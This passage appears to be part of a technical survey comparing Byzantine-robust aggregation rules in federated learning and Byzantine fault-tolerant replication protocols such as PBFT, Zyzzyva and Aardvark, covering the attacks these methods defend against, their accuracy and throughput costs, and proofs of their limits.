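With 15 participants, five of them hostile, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1. With seven hostile, they are 0.88 and 2.65.

The gap arises because a poisoner has to choose its data before training begins, so its messages change only gradually as the model changes. A Byzantine participant can watch the honest messages and respond to a tiny change in one of them by sending a completely different message, so one altered example can lead to a very different model. This matters less for performance on the training data, which depends on how accurately the server estimates the direction of improvement. In the worst case, both kinds of attacker make that estimate equally inaccurate.

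Boudou and colleagues checked the theory on a one-parameter problem with 15 participants, of whom one to seven misbehaved. The error under the worst data poisoning closely matched the predicted value, and their Byzantine attack did more harm at every number of attackers. When fewer than a third of participants are hostile, they have not proved that the gap between the two attacks exceeds a constant factor. The test used data built to be as bad as possible, so it does not show how large the gap would be in an ordinary deployment.

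Some of this instability can occur without an attacker, since an honest participant with unusual data could send the same messages as a poisoner. Suppose three honest participants send 0, −1 and 0.99, and the rule averages the closest two. It picks 0 and 0.99 and returns 0.495. If a slightly different training example makes the first participant send −0.02 instead, the closest two are −0.02 and −1, and the rule returns −0.51. The plain mean changes by less than 0.01. Selecting messages can therefore make the result depend heavily on trivial details of the data, as well as biasing it steadily towards the majority.

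For a given rule and a given f̂, performance in benign conditions does not depend on which attacker the designer plans for, because the server carries out the same calculation. The attacker's abilities do affect how much protection the rule provides in return for this loss. Using cryptographic proofs, for example, to limit participants to messages they could have computed from a fixed dataset would make the same rule more effective.

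### Attacks hidden in honest variation

Nearly any robust rule removes the messages of a crude attacker, which fall far outside the honest range, but a careful attacker stays inside that range. Suppose 100 participants send one number each, and the honest numbers follow a bell curve. Twenty colluders all send a value one standard deviation above the honest average. Almost a third of the honest numbers are at least that far above or below the average, so a filter strict enough to reject the colluders for their distance would reject those honest participants too.

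Each false message looks ordinary, but together they shift the mean by 0.2 per round, always in the same direction, so the shifts add up to 20 over 100 rounds. The random error from the 80 honest messages is typically about 0.09 per round and changes direction from round to round, so it adds up to only about 0.9. The damage comes from the colluders' coordination, which a rule that judges messages one at a time cannot detect.

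Keeping a record of past messages helps if honest participants differ only by chance, since their deviations then average out and the colluders' do not. It helps much less with heterogeneous data, because a hospital with elderly patients also deviates in the same direction every round, and so do several such hospitals.

Heterogeneity therefore increases both the accuracy lost to a strict filter when no attacker is present and the range in which an attacker's messages can pass as honest. The definition of the robustness coefficient reflects both effects, because the error it permits is a multiple of the variance among honest messages.

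Many published evaluations miss the second effect, according to *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*. The study recalibrates older attacks, which are simpler and so harder to dismiss as unrealistic than attacks designed specifically for dissimilar data. The latter often need access to honest gradients or much extra computation. In tests on standard image and other datasets, divided in several ways, the recalibrated attacks could degrade defences dramatically, and the study warns of "a false sense of security".

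### Does a filter strict enough to stop harm also stop learning?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that this difficulty is general. People train a model together because others have data that they lack. But participants can recognise a harmful contribution only if they already know what a good one looks like, in which case they have little left to learn from the others.

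Two games make the argument precise. In the first, a participant receives a model update and has to decide whether it is malicious. In the second, the participant has to use only its own data to produce a model nearly as good as one trained on all possible data. A participant's learning potential is how much better it would do in the second game with everybody's data.

The rest of the argument depends on how the defence evaluates updates. Distance-based rules accept an update if it is close enough to some reference, such as the other participants' updates. For these rules, Raynal and Troncoso argue that anyone who could choose a reference and threshold that perfectly separate good updates from bad ones could also win the second game, by searching for updates that pass the test and building a model from them. Behaviour-based rules test each update on the participant's own data. This test is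 reliable only if those data represent the whole task, in which case the participant could have trained a good model alone.

Their experiments show the conflict both with and without an attacker. One experiment trained models on MNIST using a clipping rule, which limits how far any update may lie from the participant's own. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker made very slow progress, but honest participants learned nothing in 50 passes over the data even when there was no attack. With a limit of 5, they learned quickly, but an attacker could take almost complete control of their models in the same time.

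In a test of behaviour-based rules, one participant received a tenth of the training pictures, about a fair share in a group of ten, and had to judge the others' updates. Everyone was honest, so a "harmful" update was simply one that made the model worse on the full dataset. The participant wrongly accepted 32% of harmful updates under one rule and 37% under another.

A single score can also be misleading. In a test on medical data, ten participants, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes. Under three robust rules the error rate settled at 32%, which matched the best result in an earlier study with the same set-up, but the models were predicting "no diabetes" for every patient.

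### How far the argument reaches

The theorem on distance-based rules concerns perfect filtering, but most robust rules offer a weaker guarantee. A trimmed mean keeps the result within a certain distance of the honest average without trying to identify liars, and participants can still learn a great deal from a slightly wrong result. Raynal and Troncoso reply that small errors accumulate over many rounds, as in the example of the 20 colluders. In training, however, the honest gradients usually grow as the model moves away from the honest optimum, and they pull it back. If the rule has a proven robustness coefficient and heterogeneity is limited, the drift stops at an error floor. A clipping limit chosen without regard to the honest spread does not necessarily offer that guarantee, which may be why the loosest limit failed so badly.

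The amount of conflict also depends on the data. If participants hold small samples from the same source, each gains from the others because averaging reduces random error, and a good robust rule preserves most of that gain. The MNIST tests, with two attackers among 20 participants, fit this account. Honest participants with similar data still learned, although the attackers slowed them down, but those with dissimilar data learned nothing under any of the three rules.

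The argument about behaviour-based rules also depends on the assumption that checking a model is about as hard as training one, but checking is often much easier. A thousand representative test pictures are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within a percentage point or two, but far too few to train the best possible model. A participant could therefore catch gross sabotage while still having much to learn. Many of the harmful updates in the experiment with honest participants may have been only slightly harmful, which is the hardest kind to spot. However, a small test set will probably contain no example of a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoored model would pass.

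Raynal and Troncoso leave some defences out of their analysis, including those that inspect participants' data and those that assume even attackers run the prescribed procedure. Leaving out the latter means the analysis does not cover attackers who follow the procedure but mislabel their data. The plain mean can limit the damage from these attackers without filtering anyone out. Raynal and Troncoso also did not test combinations of distance and behaviour checks, though they expect these to face the same trade-off.

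In their games, a participant also has little evidence beyond its own data and the updates it receives. An operator may have other evidence, such as a signed record of which sensor produced a reading, or proof that an update came from a dataset fixed in advance. This evidence lets a participant reject a forged message without knowing anything about the task it joined the group to learn. However, neither kind of evidence would expose a participant that honestly processes false data.

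## How much of the loss can a better aggregation rule remove?

A good rule can remove nearly all of the loss if the honest participants' data come from the same source. If their data differ, better rules still reduce the effect of random noise and avoid the faults of crude rules such as Krum and the median. However, they cannot remove the worst-case floor of f̂/(n − f̂), because in the worst case the server receives the same messages whether or not there is an attack.

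### When participants have similar data

The median has a breakdown point of about one half but an efficiency of only 64% on normally distributed readings. Other rules combine robustness with much higher efficiency. In 1977 Rudolf Beran described an estimator that fits a model distribution, such as a bell curve, as closely as possible to a smoothed histogram of the data. The estimator is as efficient as the best rule when the model is correct and there are many readings, and a few wild readings barely move it. Victor Yohai's MM-estimator of 1987 has a breakdown point of one half and can reach 95% efficiency, so about 105 honest participants give the precision of a mean over 100.

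For a single average, a rule of Yohai's kind starts from the median and measures the typical spread of the readings around it. It then takes weighted averages repeatedly until the result settles. A reading's weight falls smoothly with its distance from the centre and reaches zero at about 4.7 times the typical spread. With the ten thermometers, two false readings of 100 get no weight. When all ten are honest, the result is 19.83 degrees, an error of 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the median and 0.11 for the lightly trimmed mean. The 95% figure assumes bell-shaped scatter. The honest reading of 22.0 from the warm corner does not fit that assumption and gets only about a quarter of full weight.

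In model training, participants with the same data source differ only because each has a limited sample. If a participant averages its gradient over m examples, its random error is about 1/√m times the spread of a single example's gradient. Averaging over n participants reduces this to 1/√(mn). *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* proves that when a share α of participants is Byzantine, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

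α/√m + 1/√(mn)

for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and nowhere too flat. The trimmed mean has the same guarantee with β, the share it trims from each end, in place of α. It is therefore close to the best possible if β is only slightly larger than α.

With 100 participants holding 10,000 examples each, plain averaging has an error of about 0.001, in units of a single example's spread. Even if nobody attacks, trimming a tenth from each end adds 0.001 to the guaranteed limit on the error, and trimming four tenths adds 0.004. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a more detailed factor for a classifier in which only a few inputs matter. It replaces β, the fraction trimmed from each end, with (2β + α)/(1 − 2β), where α is the fraction of participants who are attackers. Without attackers, this factor is 0.25 at β = 0.1 and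 4 at β = 0.4, so the heavier trimming adds sixteen times as much as the lighter.

These are upper limits, and the actual loss is usually smaller. Averages over 10,000 examples are spread almost symmetrically, so the high and low values that trimming discards nearly cancel. This fits the image test in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, where the heaviest trimming lowered accuracy by just over two points on nearly equal data.

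The median's guarantee has an extra error term of 1/m, where m is the number of examples per participant, because a participant's average is still slightly skewed when m is small. For 100 participants with 10,000 examples each, this term is a negligible 0.0001. For 10,000 phones with 100 examples each, it is 0.01, ten times the error of plain averaging, so the median could be a poor choice there even without attackers.

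Wang and colleagues also point out that spreading a fixed amount of data over more participants can make robustness harder to achieve. Dividing the same million examples among 10,000 participants instead of 100 leaves 1/√(mn) at 0.001. But if a tenth of the participants are Byzantine in both cases, α/√m rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Each honest participant's average is noisier, so attackers can send messages that do more harm without standing out. If the number of attackers instead stays at ten, α/√m falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the larger group is safer.

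In simulations without attackers, Wang and colleagues found that the error grew only slowly as they divided 44,100 examples among more machines. They also trained a classifier on positions from the board game Connect-4, using ten machines, two of them Byzantine. The trimmed mean and the median both reached about 75% accuracy, as good as a model trained on all the data in one place, while the plain mean fell to 27%.

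### Krum and Multi-Krum

When participants' data differ, collecting more examples no longer brings the honest messages together, so the choice of rule matters more. Krum scores each message by its average squared distance to its n − f̂ nearest messages, including itself, and outputs only the message with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring messages, for example the best n − f̂.

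Suppose 16 honest participants each send one number, nine of them 0 and seven of them 1, so the true average is 0.44. The designer plans for one liar, so Krum scores each message by its average squared distance to the 15 nearest messages, counting itself, and outputs the message with the lowest score. Each 0 scores 0.40, because its 15 nearest messages are nine zeros and six ones, and each 1 scores 0.53, because its 15 nearest are seven ones and eight zeros. Krum therefore outputs 0 and ignores the seven participants who sent 1, although the designer planned for only one liar. Multi-Krum averages the 15 messages with the lowest scores, nine zeros and six ones, and outputs 0.40.

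Bareilles and colleagues use the same arrangement to prove a lower bound on Krum's robustness coefficient, which they define strictly as the smallest valid κ. For 16 participants and f̂ = 1, the coefficient lies between 0.88 and 6.2. The universal lower bound, which also allows for the liar being present, is only 0.07. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum, which practitioners have long preferred, is robust. When Multi-Krum averages the best 15 of the 16 messages, its coefficient is between 0.29 and 2.1.

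When attackers are rare, Multi-Krum must average about 17% of the messages before its proven upper bound drops below Krum's. This bound is also loose. For example, with f̂ = 0 and all messages averaged, Multi-Krum is the mean and its coefficient is zero, but the formula gives 1.

Multi-Krum can still do badly in benign conditions if f̂ is large, as it did in Yang and colleagues' image test.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

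*Fixing by Mixing* adds a step that works with any robust rule. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each message with the average of its n − f̂ nearest messages, including the message itself. In the example with f̂ = 1, every 0 becomes 0.40 and every 1 becomes 0.47. The median and Krum still pick the majority's value, but that value is now an average that includes most of the minority's messages.

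| Rule (true average 0.44, all honest) | Result with f̂ = 1 | Result with f̂ = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, best n − f̂ messages | 0.40 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.43 | 0 |
| Mixing, then median | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 0.40 | 0 |

Mixing does not help when f̂ = 7, where every robust rule has to output 0. The nine messages nearest to any 0 are all 0, so mixing leaves that 0 unchanged.

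Adding mixing to a rule with coefficient κ gives a coefficient of at most 8f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f̂). Krum's coefficient then shrinks in proportion to the share of liars the designer plans for, whereas without mixing it stays near 1 or above however small that share is. The trimmed mean already has the smallest possible worst-case error when everyone is honest, so mixing cannot reduce that error, though it can help in less extreme cases. The computation mixing adds grows with n², as Krum's does.

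The paper's tests on MNIST digits used 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and a very unequal division of the data. For each method, the table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly under the most damaging of five attacks and under one called Mimic, in which the Byzantine participants copy an honest one.

| Rule | Worst attack, rule alone | Worst attack, with mixing | Mimic, rule alone | Mimic, with mixing |
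|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 70.07 | 86.78 | 97.69 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 75.27 | 96.85 | 97.17 |
| Median | 19.48 | 75.20 | 64.01 | 97.38 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 79.04 | 89.83 | 96.02 |

Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.03% accuracy. With mixing, accuracy under the worst attack is 19 to 28 points lower, but this gap combines the accuracy lost to the defence with the damage from the attack. The Mimic columns are a better guide to how much accuracy the defence loses without an attack, because the server receives only messages that an honest participant could have sent. Under Mimic, the loss is about two points at most with mixing, compared with 34 for the median alone and eight for the trimmed mean alone. Mimic is not quite a benign test, since four copies give one participant's data five times its normal weight.

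Against an attack whose messages stay close to the honest average, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. The theoretical guarantee is also a poor predictor of accuracy at this size. With four liars among 17, the formula gives Krum a worse guaranteed coefficient with mixing (about 23) than without it (about 8), yet mixing raised Krum's lowest accuracy by 60 points.

### Momentum

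Momentum averages away much of the noise from small random batches before it reaches the server. In each round, a participant adds, for example, 90% of its previous message to 10% of its new gradient and sends the sum. If the model changes slowly, the random part of the message shrinks to less than a quarter of its size without momentum, but the part that comes from the participant's own data does not shrink.

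Momentum largely corrects the error in the earlier example, where one batch in ten gives a gradient of 1 and the rest give 0. Every participant's messages now fluctuate around the true average of 0.1, and their median is about 0.09 instead of 0.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, calculate how much of the error floor momentum removes. Let σ² be the variance of the batch noise in one participant's gradient. They allow the variance among honest participants' true gradients to be as large as G² + B² times the squared length of the average gradient, so participants may differ more when the model is far from its best. Up to constant factors, the floor on the squared gradient is

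- κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum
- κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum

If the variance of the batch noise is four times that of the data differences, momentum removes four fifths of the floor. Ruan and colleagues prove that neither expression can be lower in the worst case. The same upper bounds hold when every participant is honest, if κ is replaced by the rule's benign coefficient, which is smaller.

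They also tested four kinds of robust rule without attackers, training a small network on MNIST with 17 participants. With very unequal data and batches of 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and all the rules performed noticeably worse than plain averaging. With nearly equal data and batches of a single image, the rules did much worse than plain averaging when momentum was not used, but about as well when it was. With very unequal data and small batches, momentum narrowed the gap but did not close it. A gap also remained in tests on CIFAR-10 under three attacks.

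The formula with momentum gives no floor in the earlier example of two honest participants with losses w² and 2w², where G is zero and B² is 1/9. Their gradients differ everywhere except at w = 0, which is the best value for both. The floor therefore comes from disagreement about which model is best, and participants can agree on that even when their data are quite different. A model large enough to fit everyone's data well may come close to this case. The lower bound for a fixed G above zero still holds, but a designer who can choose the model has some influence over G.

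### Adaptive clipping

Clipping shortens any message longer than a set limit and keeps its direction. Researchers often clipped messages before applying a robust rule because it seemed to help. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) prove that clipping with a fixed limit breaks the rule's guarantee. Suppose all honest participants send the same message, twice as long as the limit. The server halves it and outputs the wrong value. Because the honest messages have zero variance, the guarantee requires zero error for any finite κ.

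ARC instead sets the limit on message length from the messages themselves. The server shortens the longest messages to the length of the next longest. It shortens 2(f̂/n)(n − f̂) messages, rounded down. With 17 participants, this is one message for f̂ = 1 and six for f̂ = 4, whether or not anyone is attacking. The server then applies mixing and a robust rule as before.

ARC weakens the general guarantee, since κ can rise to as much as κ + 2f̂/(n − 2f̂), which is at most three times its old value. But it also ensures that the output is never longer than the longest honest message, which limits how far attackers can push the model in the early rounds. This helps most when training starts from good parameters, where honest gradients are small.

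Allouah and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 with 17 participants and one attacker, and recorded the lowest accuracy over five attacks. ARC raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 51.6% to 67.8% on unequal data, and from 40.7% to 60.5% on more unequal data. On the more unequal data, it also raised the geometric median's accuracy from 16.0% to 60.0%. Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70%, so the trimmed mean with ARC is still about nine points short in both cases. As in the mixing tests, the attack causes part of that shortfall.

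Allouah and colleagues also prove that ARC can achieve a smaller error than the general lower bound for unequal data, under the added assumption that the honest gradients are limited in size when training starts. The improvement applies only if the number of attackers, f, is just below the breakdown point. The theorem covers at most one value of f unless the group is larger than a constant that always exceeds 640, so it does not explain the gains with 17 participants. Performance did depend on a good start in a test on MNIST, where multiplying the initial parameters by five reduced accuracy to around 10% with or without ARC, and plain averaging without attackers also did poorly.

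None of this reduces the worst-case benign loss. With nine zeros, seven ones and f̂ = 7, ARC shortens all seven ones to zero before the robust rule is applied. It can likewise shorten the gradients of honest participants with unusual data whenever those gradients are among the longest.

### Faster training with the same floor

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* divides a model's error into a part that training gradually removes and a part that remains because of data heterogeneity. The paper's methods reduce the first part almost as fast as any method can, but they do not remove the second. They combine acceleration, which uses the direction of past steps to improve new ones, with variance reduction, which uses earlier gradients to cancel noise in later ones.

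*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) reaches the same division by a different method. It treats the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient, whose squared error is at most κG² plus κB² times the squared length of the true gradient, so that existing methods for inexact gradients can be used. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number, which is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss. The paper's accelerated method needs a number proportional to the square root of the condition number. For a condition number of 10,000, it needs roughly a hundredth as many rounds, with a final error of the same order.

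A server can also use fewer rounds if it has a loss function that resembles the average loss of the honest participants, for example from a representative dataset of its own. The server then does more computing between rounds. It needs few rounds if the two losses have very similar curvatures, and more as the curvatures differ. Using fewer rounds also helps when no adversary is present, because every participant must compute and send a gradient in each round.

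However, acceleration can reduce the share of attackers that the guarantee covers. Gaucher and colleagues find that, with the most unequal data the assumptions allow, the tolerable share is of the order of 1/c for ordinary gradient descent and 1/c^1.5 for their accelerated method, where c is the condition number. For c = 100, these are 1% and 0.1%, ignoring constant factors. A designer who expects more attackers than the accelerated method tolerates may have to accept slower training, or use the faster method only while no attack is suspected.

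## How do replicated servers stay fast while nobody cheats?

The servers that keep a bank's ledger have to agree exactly, whereas a value near the right one is good enough for a trained model or a convoy of vehicles. Honest servers that process the same requests in the same order give identical answers, so the defence never has to discount an unusual but honest answer, and it avoids the loss of accuracy that robust averaging causes. It requires time, computing and extra machines instead. Identical answers also make possible a fast path, a low-overhead procedure that the servers use while every answer matches, with a slower and safer one to fall back on. Mismatched answers are a clearer sign of trouble than any available in model training.

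### Why one liar takes four servers

The standard method is state machine replication. Engineers write the service as a deterministic program, in which the same state and the same request always give the same result, and install a copy on each of n servers. The honest servers' copies stay identical if they start in the same state and carry out the same requests in the same order, so the servers only have to agree on the order. Following the replication literature, this section uses f for the number of Byzantine servers the designer plans for, which earlier sections called f̂.

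Signatures reduced the number of participants needed in the generals' problem, but they don't help in the same way when message delays are unpredictable. A silent server may be faulty or just slow, so the system has to proceed after hearing from n − f servers.

Suppose a system has three servers, one of which is malicious. Servers A and B accept a payment while messages to C are delayed. Later A is slow, so the system has to rely on B and C. If B is the malicious server, it can falsely report that it never received the payment. C correctly reports the same, and the payment is lost. Signatures would not expose B, because it has forged nothing. With four servers, three accept the payment, and any three that respond later include at least two of those. At most one of them can be malicious, so at least one will report the payment.

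Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why a system needs at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones. A system of n servers must be able to proceed with only n − f answers, because the faulty servers may never answer. But the f servers that did not answer may all be honest, so f of the answers received may be false. The honest answers must outnumber the false ones, so n − 2f must exceed f, which means n must exceed 3f.

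### PBFT

Castro and Liskov's protocol, known as PBFT, puts one server, the primary, in charge of proposing the order. The others are backups. Each request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends its request to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare round, the primary gives the request a sequence number and sends this proposal to the backups.
3. In the prepare round, each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other servers. Once a server has the proposal and matching messages from 2f backups, it knows that no other request can take that number under this primary.
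4. In the commit round, each server that has reached this point tells all the others. After 2f + 1 such messages, a server executes the request and replies to the client.
5. The client accepts a result when f + 1 servers have sent it, since at least one of them is honest.

The commit round guards against the primary's failure. If backups suspect the primary, they replace it in a procedure called a view change, and the new primary collects reports from 2f + 1 servers on what they have accepted. Any two groups of 2f + 1 servers out of 3f + 1 share at least one honest member, so at least one honest server will report any request that a server has already executed.

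With four servers, the three rounds take 24 messages between servers for each request. With 31 servers, enough for f = 10, they take 1,860. PBFT authenticates most messages with short codes based on a key that two machines share, because these take much less computation than signatures. It also groups requests into batches when load is high.

Castro and Liskov built a file system on PBFT and found it 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. The slowdown depends on how much other work the servers do. *Zyzzyva* (Kotla, Alvisi and colleagues, 2007) tested PBFT on empty requests, for which agreement is nearly all the work. PBFT handled 59,000 requests a second, which the paper's figures imply was less than half the rate of a single unreplicated server.

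*Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) later connected the two results with a calculation. PBFT uses about 16 microseconds of processing per request to reach agreement. If the service itself needs another 100 microseconds, throughput is 8,613 requests a second, compared with 10,000 without agreement. Doubling the agreement time would lower throughput only to 7,564.

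### Zyzzyva

Zyzzyva removes the prepare and commit rounds from the ordinary case. The primary sends its proposed order to the backups, and every server immediately executes the request and sends the client a reply that includes a summary of all the requests it has executed so far. If the client receives matching replies from all 3f + 1 servers, the request is complete three message delays after the client sent it.

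If only 2f + 1 to 3f replies match, the client bundles 2f + 1 of them into a certificate and sends it to the servers. The request is complete when 2f + 1 servers confirm receiving it. If the servers have executed requests in different orders, they may have to undo some of them, but an honest client only acts on a result once it is safe.

With batches of ten requests and no faults, Zyzzyva handled 86,000 requests a second, 45% more than PBFT. But Zyzzyva's fast path needs a reply from every server, so one silent backup forces requests onto the slow path. In that case, PBFT was 15% faster. The number of authentication operations per request at the busiest server explains the reversal. For f = 1 and batches of ten, it is 2.4 on Zyzzyva's fast path, 3.1 in PBFT and 3.6 on Zyzzyva's slow path. Without batching, Zyzzyva stayed ahead even with the silent backup.

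### One misbehaving machine

Clement and colleagues, several of whom had designed Zyzzyva, tested what a single machine could do if it tried to cause trouble, which is a more serious fault than going silent. The table gives throughput in requests per second for systems built to tolerate one Byzantine server, including their own protocol, Aardvark.

| System | No faults | Client sends inconsistent codes | Client floods the servers | Primary delays proposals by 10 ms | Backup floods the others |
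|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | crash | 4,853 | 251 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | crash | 5,029 | 0 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 7,873 | 37,340 | 11,706 |

The inconsistent-code attack exploits authentication codes, which take little computation. A client attaches a separate code for each server, so a hostile client can make the primary's code valid and the rest invalid. The primary accepts the request and proposes it, but the backups cannot verify it or tell whether the client or the primary is at fault. PBFT then repeatedly replaces its primary, while Zyzzyva starts a conflict-resolution procedure that its prototype did not fully implement.

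Some of these collapses therefore happened because the software was unfinished, and isolating network traffic better would prevent the crashes caused by flooding. Clement and colleagues reply that complicated recovery procedures are hard to implement and easy to overlook, so designs that depend on them tend to lead to unfinished software.

A slow primary exposes a weakness in the design of PBFT and Zyzzyva. Both replace a primary that stops, but a delay of 10 milliseconds is too short to trigger replacement and long enough to reduce throughput by over 90%. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) likewise criticise protocols that meet the formal standards of correctness even while faulty processors slow them almost to a halt.

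A system optimised for favourable conditions can fail even when no participant is malicious. Clement and colleagues tested Q/U, a protocol that has no primary and works best when clients do not compete for the same data. Twenty honest clients issuing conflicting requests reduced its throughput from 23,850 to zero.

### Aardvark's lower peak

Aardvark keeps PBFT's rounds but gives up several of the usual optimisations. Clients sign their requests, so all honest servers agree on whether a request is genuine. This lowers peak throughput by about a third. Separate network cards and work queues prevent one machine's traffic from blocking traffic from the others.

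Aardvark also replaces its primary regularly. A primary has to deliver at least 90% of the best throughput seen under the last n primaries, and after five seconds this requirement starts to rise, so even a good primary is eventually replaced. With an honest primary, the replacements reduce peak throughput by only 3%, because each takes about as much work as agreeing on one request. They delay a few requests noticeably, but 99.99% of requests finished within 15 milliseconds.

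In the absence of faults, Aardvark's peak throughput of 38,667 requests a second is 41% below Zyzzyva's. Even if attacks stopped Zyzzyva completely and left Aardvark unaffected, Zyzzyva would complete more requests over a year unless the attacks took up more than 41% of the time. However, total output is a poor measure for most services, because spare capacity at other times doesn't help customers who are locked out during an attack. A service whose demand never exceeds Aardvark's peak loses no throughput by choosing it. The gap also shrinks when each request needs more processing, falling from 41% to under 9% at 100 microseconds per request.

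Aardvark also slowed sharply when a single client flooded it. Its throughput fell to a fifth of its peak, below the range of 11,706 to 38,667 requests per second given in the paper's abstract.

### How many servers a fast path needs

A single silent server disables Zyzzyva's fast path, which needs a reply from every server. With more servers, a system can stay fast even when some are faulty. *Good-case Latency of Byzantine Broadcast* (Abraham, Nayak and colleagues, 2021) shows how many are needed when messages are signed, the primary is honest and the network delivers messages on time. The servers can decide within two message delays of the primary's proposal if and only if there are at least 5f − 1 of them, where f is the number that may be faulty. With fewer servers, down to 3f + 1, the minimum is three delays, which PBFT achieves.

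The extra servers make the commit round unnecessary. To decide after two message delays, a server must act as soon as n − f servers have voted for the proposal, before any server has recorded that the vote succeeded. If the primary then fails, its successor has to work out from n − f servers' reports whether some server has already decided.

Suppose a server has decided on request x. At least n − 2f of the servers that report to the successor voted for x, but f of them may lie, so the successor may receive only n − 3f reports of x. The other 2f may all be for a rival request, y. The successor can reliably recognise x only if n − 3f exceeds 2f, so n must be at least 5f + 1. For years researchers thought this was the minimum.

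Kuznetsov, Tonkikh and Zhang (2021), in *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus*, show how to manage with two fewer servers. If the reports contain both x and y, each signed by the old primary, then the old primary must be a liar. The successor discards the old primary's report and waits for one from another server. At most f − 1 liars remain, so at least n − 3f + 1 reports name x and at most 2f − 1 name y. x therefore appears in more reports than y whenever n is at least 5f − 1.

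For f = 1, this means the fast path needs no extra servers, because 5f − 1 and 3f + 1 are both 4. Suppose the primary, A, lies by proposing x to B and C but y to D. B receives votes for x from A and C, adds its own, and decides x. C then takes over as primary and has reports of y from A and D, plus its own report of x. The majority is for y, which is wrong, but A's two signed proposals prove that it lied. C therefore drops A's report and waits for B's, which gives it two reports of x and one of y, a majority for x.

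For f = 10, the fast path needs 49 servers, 58% more than the 31 that PBFT needs. At this size it also sends more messages, despite having fewer rounds. When every server sends its vote to every other, the fast path sends about 2,400 messages per decision, compared with 1,860 for PBFT. With four servers, the fast path sends fewer messages than PBFT, 15 compared with 24.

A designer can also choose only part of this protection. Kuznetsov and colleagues give a protocol with n = 3f + 2t − 1 servers that stays correct with up to f Byzantine servers and stays fast as long as no more than t are actually faulty. With f = 10 and t = 1, it needs 31 servers, the same number as PBFT. In most data centres, one broken machine is far more likely than ten, so this setting keeps the protocol fast during the most common kind of failure.

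The minimum number of servers depends on what they must achieve. *Optimality and Trade-offs in Fast BFT SMR* (2026) proves that 5f + 1 servers are necessary under its own definition of fast replication, which allows honest servers to receive two conflicting commands in different orders. The two results are compatible because they address different problems.

### Attacks on the switch between modes

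A system with two modes needs a rule for switching between them, and a mistake in that rule can make the system incorrect as well as slow. *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Abraham, Gueta and colleagues, 2017) showed that one Byzantine server out of four could make Zyzzyva, by then ten years old, reverse a completed request.

The flaw lies in how a new primary weighs evidence. A request completed on the slow path leaves a certificate. A request completed on the fast path leaves only matching reports from individual servers. Zyzzyva's rule gave priority to the certificate, and the attack exploits this in three stages:

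1. A, the lying primary, tells B and C that request a comes first and tells D that request b does. A client collects three replies for a and forms a certificate, but network delays mean that only A receives it.
2. B takes over as primary. D reports b, A falsely reports b as well, and so B proposes b. All four servers execute it, and the client receives four matching replies, which completes the request.
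3. C takes over, and A produces the old certificate for a. Under the rule it outranks the reports of b, so the servers undo b and execute a in its place.

If b was a payment, the recipient may already have shipped the goods. The same 2017 paper found that FaB, an earlier fast protocol, could get stuck permanently during a change of primary. A 2018 sequel with the same main title, *Revisiting Fast Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, repairs both designs.

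A simpler switch is easier to get right but slower. In a design Klaus Kursawe published in 2002, servers decide quickly if all of them name the same value, and otherwise start a standard agreement protocol from the beginning. Its correctness is almost obvious, but the fallback reuses none of the fast attempt's work. FaB and Zyzzyva were designed to reuse that work, and the errors arose in how they did so.

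An attacker that cannot falsify a result may therefore still be able to control when the system switches between its fast and slow paths. It can stay silent to force the slow path, or respond just promptly enough to avoid being replaced. Clement and colleagues conclude that designers should accept an optimisation for attack-free conditions only if a faulty machine cannot easily stop the system from using it. By that standard, Zyzzyva's fast path is a poor choice where attacks are likely, since one silent server can force the system onto the slow path. A fast path that survives t faults is better, provided that the slow path is also reasonably fast.

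### Recovery after a brief disruption

Networks stall and servers restart even without an adversary, so recovery time is also part of a system's performance in benign conditions. *Autobahn* (Giridharan, Suri-Payer and colleagues, 2024) calls a period without progress a blip and any slowness that persists afterwards a hangover. In the paper's test of HotStuff, a widely used protocol, a simulated leader failure caused a three-second blip, followed by a hangover that lasted 30% longer than the blip.

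The hangover occurs because HotStuff's leader both distributes the clients' requests and proposes their order. When ordering stops, distribution stops too. Once ordering resumes, the servers have to work through the backlog one batch at a time.

Autobahn separates distributing requests from agreeing on their order. Each server continuously sends out its own chain of request batches, and f + 1 acknowledgements prove that at least one honest server has a copy of a batch. The leader proposes only the latest batch in each chain, which stands for everything before it, so one decision can commit the whole backlog, however long the disruption lasted. In the leader-failure test, Autobahn recovered immediately. After a 20-second network split, it needed about a second to transfer the missing data and another to process it, a delay that no protocol could avoid entirely.

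This quick recovery did not reduce speed in fault-free tests with four servers spread across the United States:

| System | Delay without faults | Peak requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | 280 ms | 234,000 |
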